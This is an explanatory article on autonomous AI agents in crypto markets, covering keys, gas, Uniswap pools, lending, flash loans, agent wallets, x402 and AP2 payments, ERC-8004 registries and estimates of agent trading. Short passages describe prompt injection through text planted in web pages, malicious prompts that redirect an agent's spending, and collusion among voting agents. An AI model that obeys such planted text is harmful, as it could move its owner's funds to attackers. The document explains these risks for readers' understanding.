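# Autonomous AI agents in crypto markets and smart-contract systems

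## What are blockchains, smart contracts and AI agents?

An autonomous AI agent in a crypto market is software that holds digital money, decides what to do with it and acts without waiting for a person to approve each step. Such agents depend on two technologies. Blockchains, the shared ledgers on which Bitcoin and Ethereum run, let anyone who has a certain secret number move the funds that go with it, and a program can keep that number as well as a person can. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, let a program take a goal written in plain English and work out steps towards it. Marino and Juels (2025) wrote in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* that the number of agents using cryptocurrency had "exploded" within a year. There can be many agents but little use of them, and *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*,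 a broader survey by Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) that Juels co-edited, describes the two fields as still "in the very early stages of meaningful integration".

### Keys, transactions and blocks

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep jointly. Each stores a copy, and all follow the same procedure to agree on which transactions are valid and in what order they happened. Ethereum is the usual example for trading by software, and other blockchains differ from it mainly in speed, cost and the number of parties who run them.

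The ledger records balances against addresses, which on Ethereum are strings of 42 characters. Each ordinary address has a private key, a secret number usually written as 64 hexadecimal digits. Software computes a public key from the private key, and the address from the public key. As far as anyone knows, no existing computer can recover the private key from either. To spend from an address, the owner's software uses the private key to sign the instruction, and anyone can check that the signature fits the address without learning the key. No other authorisation is needed. *Ethereum accounts*, a page of Ethereum's developer documentation, notes that people never really hold cryptocurrency, only keys, while the funds stay on the ledger. A thief who copies a key can therefore spend the funds, and an owner who loses the only copy no longer can. Creating an address is free and requires no application,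 because it takes only a random number. A wallet is the software or contract through which a person or an agent uses a key.

A transaction is a signed instruction. It names a recipient and an amount, may carry data for a program to read, and includes a running number so that nobody can submit it twice. The sender also offers a fee for the computation, which Ethereum measures in units of gas. Charging for gas stops people from flooding the network or making it run an endless calculation. In an example from *Gas and fees*, another page of the documentation, a plain transfer of ether (ETH, Ethereum's own currency) uses 21,000 units. With a base fee of 10 gwei and a tip of 2 gwei per unit (a gwei is a billionth of an ether), the sender pays 0.000252 ETH, or about 50 cents when ether trades at $2,000. The protocol destroys the base fee, and the tip goes to whoever includes the transaction in the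 ledger. Calls to complicated programs use more gas, and the sender pays for the computation even if the transaction fails halfway.

A signed transaction takes effect only once it is included in a block. The sender's software first passes it to one of the network's computers, which checks the running number and the sender's ability to pay, adds the transaction to a queue called the mempool and forwards it to neighbouring computers. Every 12 seconds, one validator, an operator who has locked up ether as a deposit, gets a turn to fill a block with transactions from the queue. Validators can order the transactions within a block as they choose, but they tend to favour those with high tips. Anyone can run a computer on the network and watch the queue, so strangers can see a trade before it happens, and many bots are built to profit from this.

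A transaction in a block will very probably stand, and it becomes final about 15 minutes later. Validators with at least two-thirds of the deposits must vote twice, and each round of voting lasts 32 turns of 12 seconds. Edgington, who coordinates work on making this faster, calculates that finality therefore takes about 768 seconds at best and 960 on average. After that, attackers would have to forfeit at least a third of all deposited ether, almost 13 million ETH when Edgington wrote, to get a conflicting history finalised.

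Ether is the only asset that Ethereum handles natively. Every other asset on Ethereum is a token, recorded by a program on the chain that keeps a table of addresses and balances and updates it when a holder sends a valid instruction. A stablecoin is a token meant to keep a fixed value, usually one US dollar. The best known, Tether's USDT and Circle's USDC, are backed by reserves. The company issues a token for each dollar it receives and promises to pay a dollar for each token returned. Traders use stablecoins because it is hard to set a debt or a budget in a unit that can lose a tenth of its value in a day.

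### A smart contract at work: the liquidity pool

A smart contract keeps such a table. It is a program stored on the blockchain that holds assets and moves them once its conditions are met. Like a user, it has an address and a balance, but it has no private key, so its code alone determines what leaves the account. A contract can act only in response to a transaction from outside. If it is supposed to act at a certain price or time, a person or another program has to watch for that moment and send the transaction that triggers it. Much of the work for automated traders comes from this need.

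On a stock exchange a buyer needs a seller, and an order book lists what each side will accept. A liquidity pool does without the other party. The contract holds reserves of two tokens, which depositors (liquidity providers) have put in, and anyone may swap one token for the other at a price that follows from a formula. Uniswap, the exchange that made the design popular, uses this one:

x × y = k

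Here x and y are the amounts of the two tokens in the pool, and k is a number that a trade must leave unchanged, fees aside. Take a pool with 1,000 ETH and 2,000,000 USDC, so that k is 2 billion. The starting price is the ratio of the reserves, 2,000 USDC per ETH. Now a trader pays in 100,000 USDC. The pool has 2,100,000 USDC, and for the product to stay at 2 billion it must have 952.38 ETH. The trader receives the difference, 47.62 ETH. *MEV Ecosystem Evolution From Ethereum 1.0* (2024) gives the general rule; with ETH as x and USDC as y, a trader who pays a receives

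b = x − k / (y + a)

The trader in the example has paid an average of 2,100 USDC per ETH, 5 per cent more than the starting price. The average price is (y + a) / x, so a payment equal to 5 per cent of the pool's USDC raises the average price to 5 per cent above the starting price. A payment of 1,000,000 USDC would raise it to 3,000 USDC per ETH. Large trades in small pools are therefore expensive, and an agent that ignores the size of the pool will overpay.

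The trade also raises the pool's price to 2,205 USDC per ETH. If ether still sells for 2,000 USDC elsewhere, somebody can buy 47.62 ETH there for 95,238 USDC, sell it to the pool for 100,000 and keep 4,762 before fees. That sale returns the pool to its original balances. Uniswap's second version, described in *Uniswap v2 Core* (Adams, Zinsmeister and Robinson, 2020), relies on such arbitrage (trading on a price gap between two markets) to keep the pool's price near the outside price, within a margin that the fee determines.

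*An analysis of Uniswap markets* (2019) gives the rule with a fee as (x − b)(y + γa) = k, where 1 − γ is the fee. Only the payment left after the fee counts towards the price. Uniswap's second version charges 0.30 per cent, so γ is 0.997 and the trader gets 47.48 ETH instead of 47.62. The fee stays in the pool and belongs to the liquidity providers. In newer versions, each provider can choose a price range within which the formula applies.

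Price impact is the effect of a trade on its own price. Slippage, as Uniswap defines it, is how much the price moves between when a trader submits a transaction and when it executes, during which other people's trades may go through first. Traders guard against slippage by writing a slippage limit into the transaction, such as "at least 47 ETH". If the swap would pay out less, the contract cancels it and the trader loses only the gas fee.

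### Lending, oracles and flash loans

Smart contracts can also make loans. A contract cannot verify a borrower's income or enforce repayment in court, so it requires collateral worth more than the loan. For example, if ether trades at $2,000, a borrower could deposit 10 ETH, worth $20,000, and borrow 12,000 USDC. The borrower can spend that money without selling any ether, the people who supplied the USDC earn interest, and the collateral is worth $8,000 more than the debt.

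If ether falls, the spare $8,000 shrinks. The contract therefore sets a level, say a debt of 80 per cent of the collateral's value, beyond which it allows liquidation, the forced sale of the collateral. In the example, the debt reaches that level when ether falls to $1,500. Because the contract cannot act unprompted, it rewards anyone who repays part of the debt with ether worth perhaps 5 per cent more than the repayment. Bots compete for these rewards.

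All this needs a price, but a lending contract cannot access data outside the blockchain on its own. An oracle is a service that supplies that data. Allen and colleagues explain that a good oracle ensures that a figure came from a particular source, but cannot ensure that the source was right. A contract can instead read the price from a liquidity pool, but one large purchase moves that price, as the 47.62 ETH trade did. Adams and colleagues describe an attack in which someone buys ether from the pool, triggers a contract that relies on the inflated price, and sells the ether back. They propose averaging the price over time, though a longer average is more out of date as well as harder to manipulate. Hydration is a decentralised finance (DeFi) network, meaning that it offers financial services run by smart contracts. White, in *Hydration exploited for $2.23 million*, records how an attacker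 forged a price update in December 2026 that made Hydration value a small deposit at billions of dollars, and then borrowed about 1,421 ETH against it.

A flash loan needs no collateral because the borrower takes the money and repays it within a single transaction. Blockchain transactions are atomic, meaning that either every step succeeds or the ledger stays unchanged, except that the gas is still paid. In Uniswap's second version, the pool hands over the tokens, runs the borrower's code and then checks its balances. If the repayment and the 0.30 per cent fee are missing, the whole transaction reverts, including the loan. Without any capital of their own, honest traders can use flash loans to close price gaps, and attackers can use them to move a pool's price with millions, as long as the whole scheme fits into one transaction.

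### Bots, learned systems and agents

Programs were doing these jobs before language models could, and people now call nearly all such programs "agents". In the narrower sense, an AI agent is software that pursues a goal by choosing its own actions and using tools. It observes, decides and acts in a repeating loop.

Suppose an agent is instructed to keep half of its owner's holdings in ether. The language model first receives text containing the instruction, the wallet's balance, current pool prices and perhaps the day's news. It then writes out a next step, such as a request to use a tool called "swap" with 500 USDC. Because the model can only produce text, a surrounding program recognises the request, builds the transaction, gets the wallet to sign it and sends it. The program then adds the outcome to the text for the next round. If the swap failed because the price had moved, the error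 message becomes part of the model's input, and the model may propose a smaller amount, a different pool or a pause. The ability to respond in ways that no programmer listed in advance makes such agents appealing, but it also creates much of the risk.

A trading bot, by contrast, follows fixed rules and does not learn. For example, a rule might tell it to sell to a pool whenever the pool's price exceeds the outside price by more than the fee and the gas. The same inputs always produce the same action, so anyone who can read the code can predict what the bot will do. When it loses money, either the rule was bad or the market has changed in a way the bot's author did not foresee.

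A learned trading system gets its behaviour from training. The designer picks the inputs (the last hour's prices, say), the permitted actions (buy, sell or hold) and a score such as profit. The program then adjusts its internal numbers, on past data or by trial and error, until the score improves. Nobody wrote the resulting strategy, and it may be hard to work out from those numbers. The system can use only the inputs and actions the designer provided, so the one in this example could not take in a news article or open a loan.

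The language model inside an agent is also trained, but mostly on general text, and usually without market profit as part of the score. It takes its goal in words, accepts almost any document as input and can combine tools in ways its designers did not plan. The same input can lead to different actions, because models usually choose their words partly at random. Instructions and data also reach the model in the same form, so it may follow a sentence planted in a web page as if it were an instruction. This attack, called prompt injection, does not work on a bot whose only inputs are numbers.

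The literature does not always distinguish between fixed-rule bots, learned models and language-model agents. Marino and Juels note that "agent" has historically meant any software that autonomously carries out tasks towards a goal set by a human, which includes even the simplest bot. Allen and colleagues use "AI" and "machine learning" interchangeably, so the same term can refer to a price-forecasting network or a language-model agent. The distinction matters because evidence about one kind may not apply to another. If trial-and-error learners behave oddly in a simulated market, that does not establish that an agent with instructions in English would do the same, and a fixed-rule bot's profits do not indicate how either would perform. The kinds are also combined in practice, since an agent can write a bot and leave it running, or use a learned forecast as one of its tools.

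### How a blockchain differs from a bank

Any of these programs could trade through a bank or a broker. On a blockchain, the people who could stop a trade are different, and there are often fewer of them.

Banks have to identify their customers, so a program can only use a bank account that belongs to an identified person or company. A blockchain address doesn't require a name, and Uniswap's contracts accept trades from any address. Regulators do commonly require the exchanges that convert tokens into ordinary money to identify their users. Marino and Juels point out that some exchanges enforce this poorly, and that the spread of stablecoins gives users less reason to convert their tokens.

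A bank can also freeze an account or hold a payment. On Ethereum, no single company can do that to ether, and Uniswap states that no party can pause its core contracts. But much of the money is subject to exceptions. Stablecoin issuers such as Circle and Tether can block an address from moving their tokens. Some contracts can be upgraded. Users send requests to one contract, which forwards them to a second, and whoever has the administrator's key can replace the second with a new program. Some networks also have an emergency authority. Arbitrum, which runs on top of Ethereum, has a Security Council that froze over $70 million of stolen funds, according to Protos' *More oracle exploits as Ostium loses over $20M* (2026).

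Reversing a transaction is harder than freezing funds. A bank can often recall a payment sent to the wrong recipient, but someone who sends tokens to the wrong address can only ask for them back. The operators of small networks sometimes intervene. When someone created unbacked tokens on Meter, its operators paused the chain and warned that later transactions "may not be honored", as White reports in *Meter token prices crash after unauthorized mint*. Edgington is strictly right that no social consensus has ever rewritten Ethereum's history, but in 2016 most of Ethereum's users adopted a software change that took ether out of a thief's reach and returned it to the investors in a fund called The DAO. The old transactions stayed on the ledger but no longer had any effect.

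Anyone can see a payment on Ethereum, listed under addresses instead of names, whereas a bank shows a payment to the parties and, on request, to the authorities. Investigators can often link an address to a person once its funds pass through an exchange that has checked identities, but services that pool many users' funds can prevent them from tracing the money. The ledger also doesn't record whether a transaction came from a person, a fixed-rule bot or an agent that uses a language model, because a valid signature looks the same in each case.

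## How does an AI agent hold funds and make payments on a blockchain?

Suppose a person has 10,000 USDC on deposit with a lending contract that pays 4 per cent a year, and tells an AI agent, "Keep my dollars in the best-paying lender." A blockchain only executes exact instructions with valid signatures, so the agent's software has to work out which contract to call and with what numbers, and then obtain a signature. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Alqithami, 2026), a survey of 317 studies, systems and standards, divides this work into six stages: observing, reasoning, planning, authorising, executing and verifying. Ordinary code can check part of each stage, and the rest depends on the language model's judgement.

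### From a sentence to a settled transaction

The agent starts by reading the current rates. Its software queries a computer on the network, usually one run by a specialist company, for the owner's balance and the interest that each lending contract pays. For past rates it queries an indexer, a service that turns the ledger into a searchable database. Code can compare data from two providers, and Alqithami advises flagging disagreements instead of averaging the figures. The model has to decide which lenders to consider and what "best-paying" means, and the owner gave no instructions about risk. One lender may pay 6 per cent only because borrowers are briefly short of dollars, another because it pays part of the interest in its own token, which could lose its value.

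Suppose the model picks a lender paying 6 per cent, two points more than the current one. On 10,000 USDC, the difference earns $200 a year, or about 55 cents a day, so a move that costs $2 in gas pays for itself in four days. Code can calculate this, but whether the rate will last four days is a guess. The model then writes an intent, which is a structured statement of the desired outcome and its limits. Here, the intent is to move 10,000 USDC from the first lender to the second, spend at most $3 on gas, and give up after ten minutes. Code can check every field against rules the owner has set, such as a list of approved lenders, but it cannot check whether the intent matches what the owner meant. Alqithami proposes a common format for intents so that different wallets could check them in the same way, but so far this is only an item on a research agenda.

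Moving 10,000 USDC from one lender to another takes three calls. The first withdraws the money from the first lender, the second permits the other lender's contract to take 10,000 USDC from the wallet, and the third makes the deposit. Each call begins with a four-byte code for the function, followed by its arguments in a fixed encoding. USDC's contract counts in millionths of a dollar, so the software has to write 10,000 USDC as 10,000,000,000. Ether has 18 decimal places, and a program that confuses the two will be wrong by a factor of a trillion. Careful designs use established code libraries for the encoding and unit conversion. They also take contract addresses from a verified list, because a model that writes out a 42-character address from memory may get it wrong. The software also needs a rule for how much the second call permits. Many applications ask for unlimited permission to save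 gas later, which lets the contract take any USDC the wallet ever holds.

Before anyone signs a transaction, the software can simulate its calls on a copy of the chain's current state. The simulation shows how balances would change, which permissions the wallet would grant, how much gas the calls would use and whether any would fail. If the wallet would lose 10,000 USDC and no deposit would be recorded, code can block the transaction. But a deposit with a fraudulent lender may pass the simulation, and the chain's state can change before the real transaction runs.

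The next step is authorisation, in which a policy program checks the final transactions against the owner's limits and the owner may have to confirm them. The wallet then signs them, and the software sends them either to the public queue or through a private channel that hides them from bots until they are in a block. Hiding a deposit matters less than hiding a swap, because a deposit has no price that someone else could push up before it goes through.

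Once the transactions are in a block, code reads the receipts and compares the new balances with the intended result. If they differ, the model is called again. For example, the withdrawal may have worked but the second lender had reached its deposit limit, leaving the money idle. The agent must then try another lender, return the money to the first or ask the owner. Retrying is risky because an agent that wrongly treats a payment as failed can sign a new one with the next sequence number (nonce), and the network will execute both.

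### How much authority the agent gets

An owner need not hand over the whole sequence. Alqithami sorts agents into five patterns by how much of it they may carry out:

- A read-only agent reports that the second lender pays 6 per cent and leaves the rest to the owner.
- Under simulation and intent generation, the agent also prepares and simulates the move, and the owner reads a preview and signs.
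- Delegated execution lets the agent make the move itself, within limits that a smart contract enforces.
- With autonomous signing, the agent can get a transaction signed without a person's approval, provided that it passes whatever checks the operator has set up.
- In a multi-agent workflow, one agent proposes the move, others assess the risk and vote, and a simple program executes any proposal that wins enough votes.

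Even a read-only agent can cost its owner money if somebody feeds it false data. When the owner signs each transaction, safety depends on them reading long technical previews, perhaps in a hurry because the market is moving, and an owner who must approve every small adjustment will soon want to stop. Alqithami sees this as what pushes designs towards more autonomy, and recommends that applications handling significant sums start with previews or delegated limits. The survey is less clear about autonomous signing. It describes the agent's authority in one place as full but constrained by policy, and in another as broad with minimal limits on individual transactions, so two products could both fit the label and expose their owners to very different losses.

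Voting among agents helps only if they fail independently. In the survey, Alqithami names collusion as the main danger of this pattern and also warns that many agents share the same underlying language models. Three verifiers that run on one model may all accept the same false report without colluding.

### Who can sign

The simplest arrangement is to give the agent the private key. This requires no other company and works on any chain, but it puts no limits on what the agent can do with the funds, and anyone who gets the key from the agent's files can take them. Alqithami says an agent should never keep a long-lived key in its memory or files. Some owners may still accept the risk for a wallet holding a few dollars.

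A provider can instead hold the key and sign only transactions that comply with a policy. The agent submits a transaction, and the provider's server checks, for example, that the recipient is on a list and the day's total is below $500. Some providers keep the key in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that runs a program its operator can neither read nor alter. Others use threshold signing, in which several parties each hold a share of the key and a minimum number of them can jointly produce an ordinary signature without assembling the key. If the agent's server, the owner's phone and a policy service each hold one share, and any two can sign, a thief who takes over the agent's server cannot sign anything with its share alone. But the server and the phone can also sign without the policy service, so the service cannot enforce its rules on those payments. Requiring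 the service's share for every signature enforces the rules, but an outage at the service then stops every payment.

Several companies offer wallets for AI agents. *x402 concepts*, from the custody company Fireblocks, describes an agent that signs payments through a Fireblocks vault. In late 2024, the American exchange Coinbase released AgentKit, a code library that connects a language model to a wallet and to ready-made actions such as transfers and swaps. Coinbase's Agentic Wallets, released in early 2026, keep the key in Coinbase's systems and apply spending limits that the owner sets.

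A third option puts the limits on the blockchain. ERC-4337 is a standard that gives users a wallet that is itself a smart contract, without changing Ethereum's protocol. Alchemy's *What is account abstraction* dates its central contract, the EntryPoint, to 1 March 2023. An agent signs a request called a UserOperation. Because a contract cannot start a transaction, an operator called a bundler packs several of these requests into one ordinary transaction and sends it to the EntryPoint. The EntryPoint calls the wallet's contract to check the signature and the request, and runs the request if both are acceptable. Another contract, the paymaster, can cover the gas so that the agent needs no ether.

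Because the wallet's contract can apply any test its designers write, it can recognise more than one key. The owner keeps the main key and gives the agent a session key, which has narrow permissions and expires. In the lending example, the session key might work for 30 days, only at three named lenders and only for deposits and withdrawals of up to 10,000 USDC. At some lenders, the withdrawal function takes the recipient's address as an argument. Unless the session key's rules fix that address, a thief who steals the key can withdraw everything to their own account. If the rules do fix it, the thief can do little more than move the owner's money between those lenders, although the contract that enforces the rules may have bugs.

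EIP-7702, which Ethereum adopted in its Pectra upgrade of May 2025, brings similar features to existing addresses. The owner signs an authorisation that attaches a contract's code to the address, which can then batch calls or accept session keys without the owner having to move funds to a new address. The original private key can still override every limit, so session keys protect the owner only as long as the agent has no access to that key.

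A rule on the blockchain is public and still applies if an attacker takes over the agent's server, but it is slow and costly to change. A provider can update its policy in minutes and use information that a contract lacks, such as whether today's behaviour looks unusual, but the owner has to trust the provider to apply the policy and stay in business. Designers can combine the two by having a provider protect the session key and the wallet's contract limit what that key can do.

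### Paying for a web page: x402

The agent may also want to buy something, such as a 5-cent risk report on the second lender. Most sellers of data ask customers to open an account, leave a card number and use a password-like string called an API key. The x402 protocol replaces these steps with a payment inside the web request. It is named after status code 402, "Payment Required", which the designers of the web set aside in 1997 and hardly anyone used. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up*, a summary of research Visa commissioned from the data firm Artemis, reports that Coinbase and the internet company Cloudflare incubated x402, which launched in May 2025, and that the Linux Foundation now looks after it.

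Cloudflare's *x402* and the documentation of Polygon, another blockchain, give the same sequence:

1. The agent's software requests the report from the seller's server.
2. The server replies with code 402 and the payment terms: the price, the token, the blockchain and the seller's address.
3. The software signs an authorisation to transfer 5 cents in USDC to that address, and repeats the request with the signature attached.
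4. The server checks the signature or has a facilitator do so. A facilitator is a service that verifies payments for sellers, submits them to the blockchain and pays the gas.
5. The USDC contract moves the money, and the server returns the report with a receipt.

The authorisation covers one transfer of one amount. The seller gets no standing permission to charge again, and the agent needs neither ether nor an account with the seller. Sellers can also have the buyer authorise a maximum and charge only for what the buyer used, or collect many payments and settle them later, according to Coinbase's *How it works*. Hardly anyone seems to use the maximum-price option. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found 259 listings that offered it in Coinbase's catalogue of x402 services, and 185 of them came from one address that had never received a payment.

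The signature proves that the payer agreed to pay, but not that an AI agent was involved, that the owner wanted the report or that the report is any good. x402 has no equivalent of a card chargeback, so a buyer who receives a useless report has to ask the seller for a refund.

### Proof of permission: AP2 and the card networks

*Who's Actually Paying?*, Hodge's (2026) analysis for the blockchain-tracing company TRM Labs, describes Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) as a framework for verifying that a user authorised an agent's purchases. In the version Google announced in September 2025, the proof of authorisation consists of cryptographically signed digital documents called mandates. An intent mandate records what the user asked for in advance, such as "two concert tickets, at most $200, as soon as they go on sale". A cart mandate fixes the exact items and price, and the user signs it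 if they are present. Otherwise, the agent relies on the intent mandate. A payment mandate shows the bank or card network that an agent took part in the purchase.

A mandate provides evidence in a dispute. If the agent paid $300 for tickets, anyone can compare the cart with the limit in the intent. A mandate helps much less when the instructions are vague. If the owner in the lending example had signed a mandate for "the best-paying lender", a deposit with a reckless lender at 9 per cent would comply with it. AP2 and x402 can work together, with AP2 documenting permission and x402 moving the money. *The honest number behind AI agent payments*, published by a16z crypto, a venture-capital investor in the field, notes that Google has built x402 into its protocol.

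Visa lists AP2, along with its own Trusted Agent Protocol and Visa Intelligent Commerce, as ways to extend existing card authorisation and fraud controls to purchases that an agent starts. Mastercard launched a comparable scheme, Agent Pay, in 2025. OpenAI and the payment company Stripe have a protocol that lets a user complete a purchase inside a chat. Stripe also built the Machine Payments Protocol (MPP) with the blockchain firm Tempo and contributions from Visa. MPP launched in March 2026, uses the same 402 reply as x402, and can settle in stablecoins or ordinary money. In its first few weeks, it handled about 115,000 transactions worth about $25,000 in total.

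Visa concedes that none of this settles who pays for a mistake. If a malicious prompt redirects an agent's spending, the loss could fall on the user, the agent's operator, the model's developer or the merchant. Chargeback rules are also designed for single, clear orders placed at human speed, but an agent may make thousands of payments an hour, some of them to other agents.

### Looking up a stranger: ERC-8004

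An agent has no obvious way to judge a report it buys from an unknown seller. ERC-8004, which went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026, provides three public registries to help with this, each a smart contract. The identity registry gives each agent a unique token that points to a file with the agent's description, web addresses and payout wallet. The reputation registry stores scores from clients, each tagged with what it measures, such as "uptime". The validation registry is meant to hold independent checks of an agent's work, such as one from a validator that repeats the computation and loses a deposit if it lies.

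Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every identity and reputation record up to 13 May 2026 on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base, a low-cost network that Coinbase started. They counted about 173,000 registered agents. Only roughly 12,000 of these had a valid file with at least one working web address (3 per cent of agents on Ethereum, 4 per cent on BNB Smart Chain and 15 per cent on Base). On Ethereum, 1 per cent of wallets owned 58.5 per cent of the registrations, many of them created in bulk.

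The review scores were even less reliable. The registry forbids owners to rate their own agents, but an owner can create another address for free and rate from there. Xiong and colleagues searched for Sybils, groups of addresses that appear to act together under one controller, and flagged 73.5 per cent of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2 per cent on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6 per cent on Base. Without the flagged reviews, 86.8 per cent of the rated agents on Base had no valid reviews. Faking or ruining a reputation cost a median of 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two chains. Even honest scores are hard to combine, because one reviewer may rate uptime and another the rate of successful tasks. An agent's identity is also a transferable token, so whoever buys it gets its reviews too.

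Independent checks could fix some of this, but Xiong and colleagues found no confirmed deployment of the validation registry on any of the three main networks. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) omits that registry because it had no meaningful content. For now, an agent that chooses a seller by its ERC-8004 score relies on a score the seller could have bought for pennies.

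### How many payments agents make

Payment counts can be inflated in the same way, because a person can pay their own address through x402 and the facilitator covers the gas. KPMG's *The next era of payments* gives headline totals of 161 million transactions and $43.6 million for February 2026, and mentions no filter for payments to oneself.

Ling and colleagues made the most detailed attempt to separate real purchases from the rest. They examined every x402 payment they could identify on Base between 17 September 2025 and 23 June 2026, almost 137 million payments worth $44.1 million, and traced whether the money reached anyone outside the payer's group. They linked addresses into clusters, mainly by who first funded them, and looked for recipients that sent their takings back to the treasury that had supplied the payers. They took this approach because the usual signs of fake trading, such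 as regular timing and identical small amounts, also appear when a genuine agent calls a service at a fixed price. One treasury funding many wallets is also weak evidence, since companies that run wallets for their customers' agents do this too.

By this test, 21.2 per cent of the payments were fictitious, meaning that the payer and recipient were the same wallet or the money never left a closed loop. These made up 54 per cent of the value. Another 63.8 per cent of the payments took place within a linked cluster, which may mean faked activity or one company's internal bookkeeping. Only 15 per cent went to a recipient outside any cluster the researchers could link to the payer. Genuine commerce totalled between $187,861, the amount shown to have reached a service in Coinbase's catalogue, and $20.3 million, the amount that could not be proven fictitious. The upper figure includes the payments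 within clusters, so the true total is probably much lower. The catalogue's 25,163 listings on Base led to only 811 recipients, of which 249 had ever earned $10 or more.

Hodge estimated how much of the commerce came from agents, starting with $52.7 million in 198.9 million payments on Base, Solana and Polygon since May 2025. Removing self-payments, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers left $25.6 million. Under a permissive test, Hodge counted any payer whose payments varied in size and averaged less than a dollar. These payers accounted for 7.5 per cent of the remaining value, or about $1.9 million over some 16 months. A strict test also required activity over several months and either an ERC-8004 registration or payments to more than one seller, which reduced the share to 0.6 per cent, or about $150,000. Hodge separately estimates that agents move $5,000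 to $11,000 a month in 2026, which fits the strict test much better.

In these tests, Hodge treats a payer that repeats one price as a script. This is debatable because, as Hodge acknowledges, many real agents may use a single service and so drop out of the count. Conversely, a script that varies its payment amounts passes the permissive test.

| Count | Coverage | Payments | Value | After filtering |
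|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ling and colleagues | Base, September 2025 to June 2026 | 136.7 million | $44.1 million | $0.19 million to $20.3 million not shown to be fictitious |
| Hodge | Base, Solana and Polygon, May 2025 to September 2026 | 198.9 million | $52.7 million | $25.6 million in likely commerce, of which $0.15 million to $1.9 million by agents |
| Visa | All x402 activity that Artemis tracks, May 2025 to April 2026 | 109.6 million after filtering | Not given | $15.0 million |

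Visa's totals imply an average payment of about 14 cents, although Visa writes of "a fraction of a cent". The totals come from Artemis, whose filter classed an average of 64 per cent of transactions between November 2025 and February 2026 as "gamed", according to Four Pillars' *x402 on Polygon real or gamed*. Artemis keeps its method secret to stop cheats from adapting to it, so outsiders cannot check it. A widely reported figure for one 30-day period was $24 million, but only $3 million of that appeared on the blockchain, and a16z crypto uses the same filter to reduce the figure to $1.6 million. Visa and a16z crypto both rely on Artemis, so agreement between them is not independent confirmation.

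Monthly x402 volume fell from $5.15 million in November 2025 to $1.19 million in May 2026, according to Artemis data in CryptoSlate's *Tiny x402 payments expose the approval gap holding AI agents back*. Hodge attributes much of the volume in late 2025 to speculation, including the minting of joke tokens, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean that agents were buying less.

### Do agents need crypto?

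An agent needs a blockchain to carry out the instruction at the start of this section, because the lenders are smart contracts and accept only on-chain payments. In *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, Gong (2026) expects agents to transact first in DeFi because it doesn't put them through the checks a bank runs on new customers. Gong adds that this does not make DeFi safer, and does not regard blockchains as a foundation for all of finance.

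The claim is harder to defend for an agent that buys data or computing time. Allen and colleagues see promise in crypto's low fees and in accounts that need no human owner. But they ask crypto's supporters, who so far have mostly shown that such payments are feasible, to quantify the benefits over centralised payment.

The usual argument for paying by blockchain instead of by card is that card payments often carry a fixed charge of tens of cents, which rules out a 5-cent sale. Ling and colleagues estimate that the gas for all 137 million payments on Base came to about $355,583, or a quarter of a cent each. That is about 5 per cent of a 5-cent sale. But a service might realistically charge only a tenth of a cent per call, and the gas would then cost more than twice as much as the call.

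Circle, which issues USDC, avoids paying gas on every payment by collecting signed authorisations and settling the net amounts in batches. Between settlements, the company keeps a running tab. A data seller can do much the same without a blockchain by billing customers monthly or drawing down a prepaid balance. Crypto is clearly cheaper than a separate card payment for every call, but it is uncertain whether it saves money compared with a prepaid balance, which is the more relevant alternative.

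x402 also spares the buyer from opening an account with each seller, which matters to an agent that finds a new supplier in the middle of a task. MPP shows that this advantage does not depend on a blockchain, since it uses the same exchange of messages and can settle in ordinary money. Visa expects cards to serve larger purchases on a person's behalf and stablecoins to serve tiny payments between programs. Visa earns money from cards and helped to build MPP, so it has an interest in a future with room for both. From the other side of the market, a16z crypto describes a seller whose customers are sales teams that want leads and do not care how their agents pay.

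Getting the owner's consent may be the harder problem. CryptoSlate reports that many wallets still ask a person to approve each payment, which can take more time than the payment is worth. Session keys and mandates address this, but a card company can also set a spending limit. Showing that agents are better off with crypto would require pricing the same purchases with and without it, including gas, failed deliveries, fraud and the effort of opening accounts. Counts of x402 payments cannot show this because they record what buyers paid, not what the alternative would have cost.

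## How much do AI agents trade, and do they make money?

There is no reliable figure for the share of crypto trading done by automated accounts, let alone by language-model agents. The ledger does not record what kind of trader signed a transaction. An address that trades every few seconds through the night is probably run by a program, but the timing does not show whether that program uses a language model. Counting addresses does not help, because one owner can run hundreds. Marino and Juels raise this as a problem for tracing harm to an agent, and it is equally a problem for measuring the market.

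*Who's trading your crypto?* (Ang, 2026) reports that more than 150,000 people had opened accounts for AI agents at the American broker Robinhood by late September 2026. That is about 0.5% of its 29 million users, and some of these accounts may never trade crypto, since Robinhood also sells shares. The exchanges OKX, Binance and Bybit have added similar features. Alex Svanevik, who runs the blockchain-analysis company Nansen, told Ang that trading through agents would be the norm by 2028, but that the turning point had not yet come.

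Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) give a more detailed count in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, which describes two fleets of agents that their own firm, DX Research Group, built and ran. In the first, customers put real ether into 3,505 vaults, each with its own language-model agent. Over 21 days in February and March 2026, the agents made about 300,000 transactions on Base and traded about $20 million. Hodge estimated that agents spent at most $11,000 a month through x402, so they seem to use much more money for trading than for x402 payments.

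A crypto project's label is a poor guide to whether an AI agent is trading. In *Paper Agents, Paper Gains*, Yu, Zhao and Sui (2026) found that 1,035 of 1,900 crypto projects tagged as AI presented themselves as DeFi trading or investment agents. They examined ten of these, favouring large projects of different types. Only three actively traded pooled money, and one of those was a contest. The others gave advice, ran simulations or moved deposits between lenders and similar services. Even when a project published its addresses, Yu and colleagues could not establish whether the agent or a person initiated the trades.

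### Truth Terminal and the agent-run funds

Truth Terminal, the most famous early case, did little trading. It was an AI agent with a public following and a wallet that held GOAT, a memecoin (a token with no business or asset behind it, whose price depends on attention). The agent promoted GOAT, and the value of its holding rose above $1 million, according to Marino and Juels. It also received money from the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. At the end of November 2025, it managed $17,485 in assets, according to Yu and colleagues.

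An agent can profit from a token in this way by persuading other people to buy what it already owns, so the profit does not show that it can judge prices or trade at better prices than others do. The gain is also unrealized until the agent sells, and selling a large holding into a small liquidity pool would push the price down.

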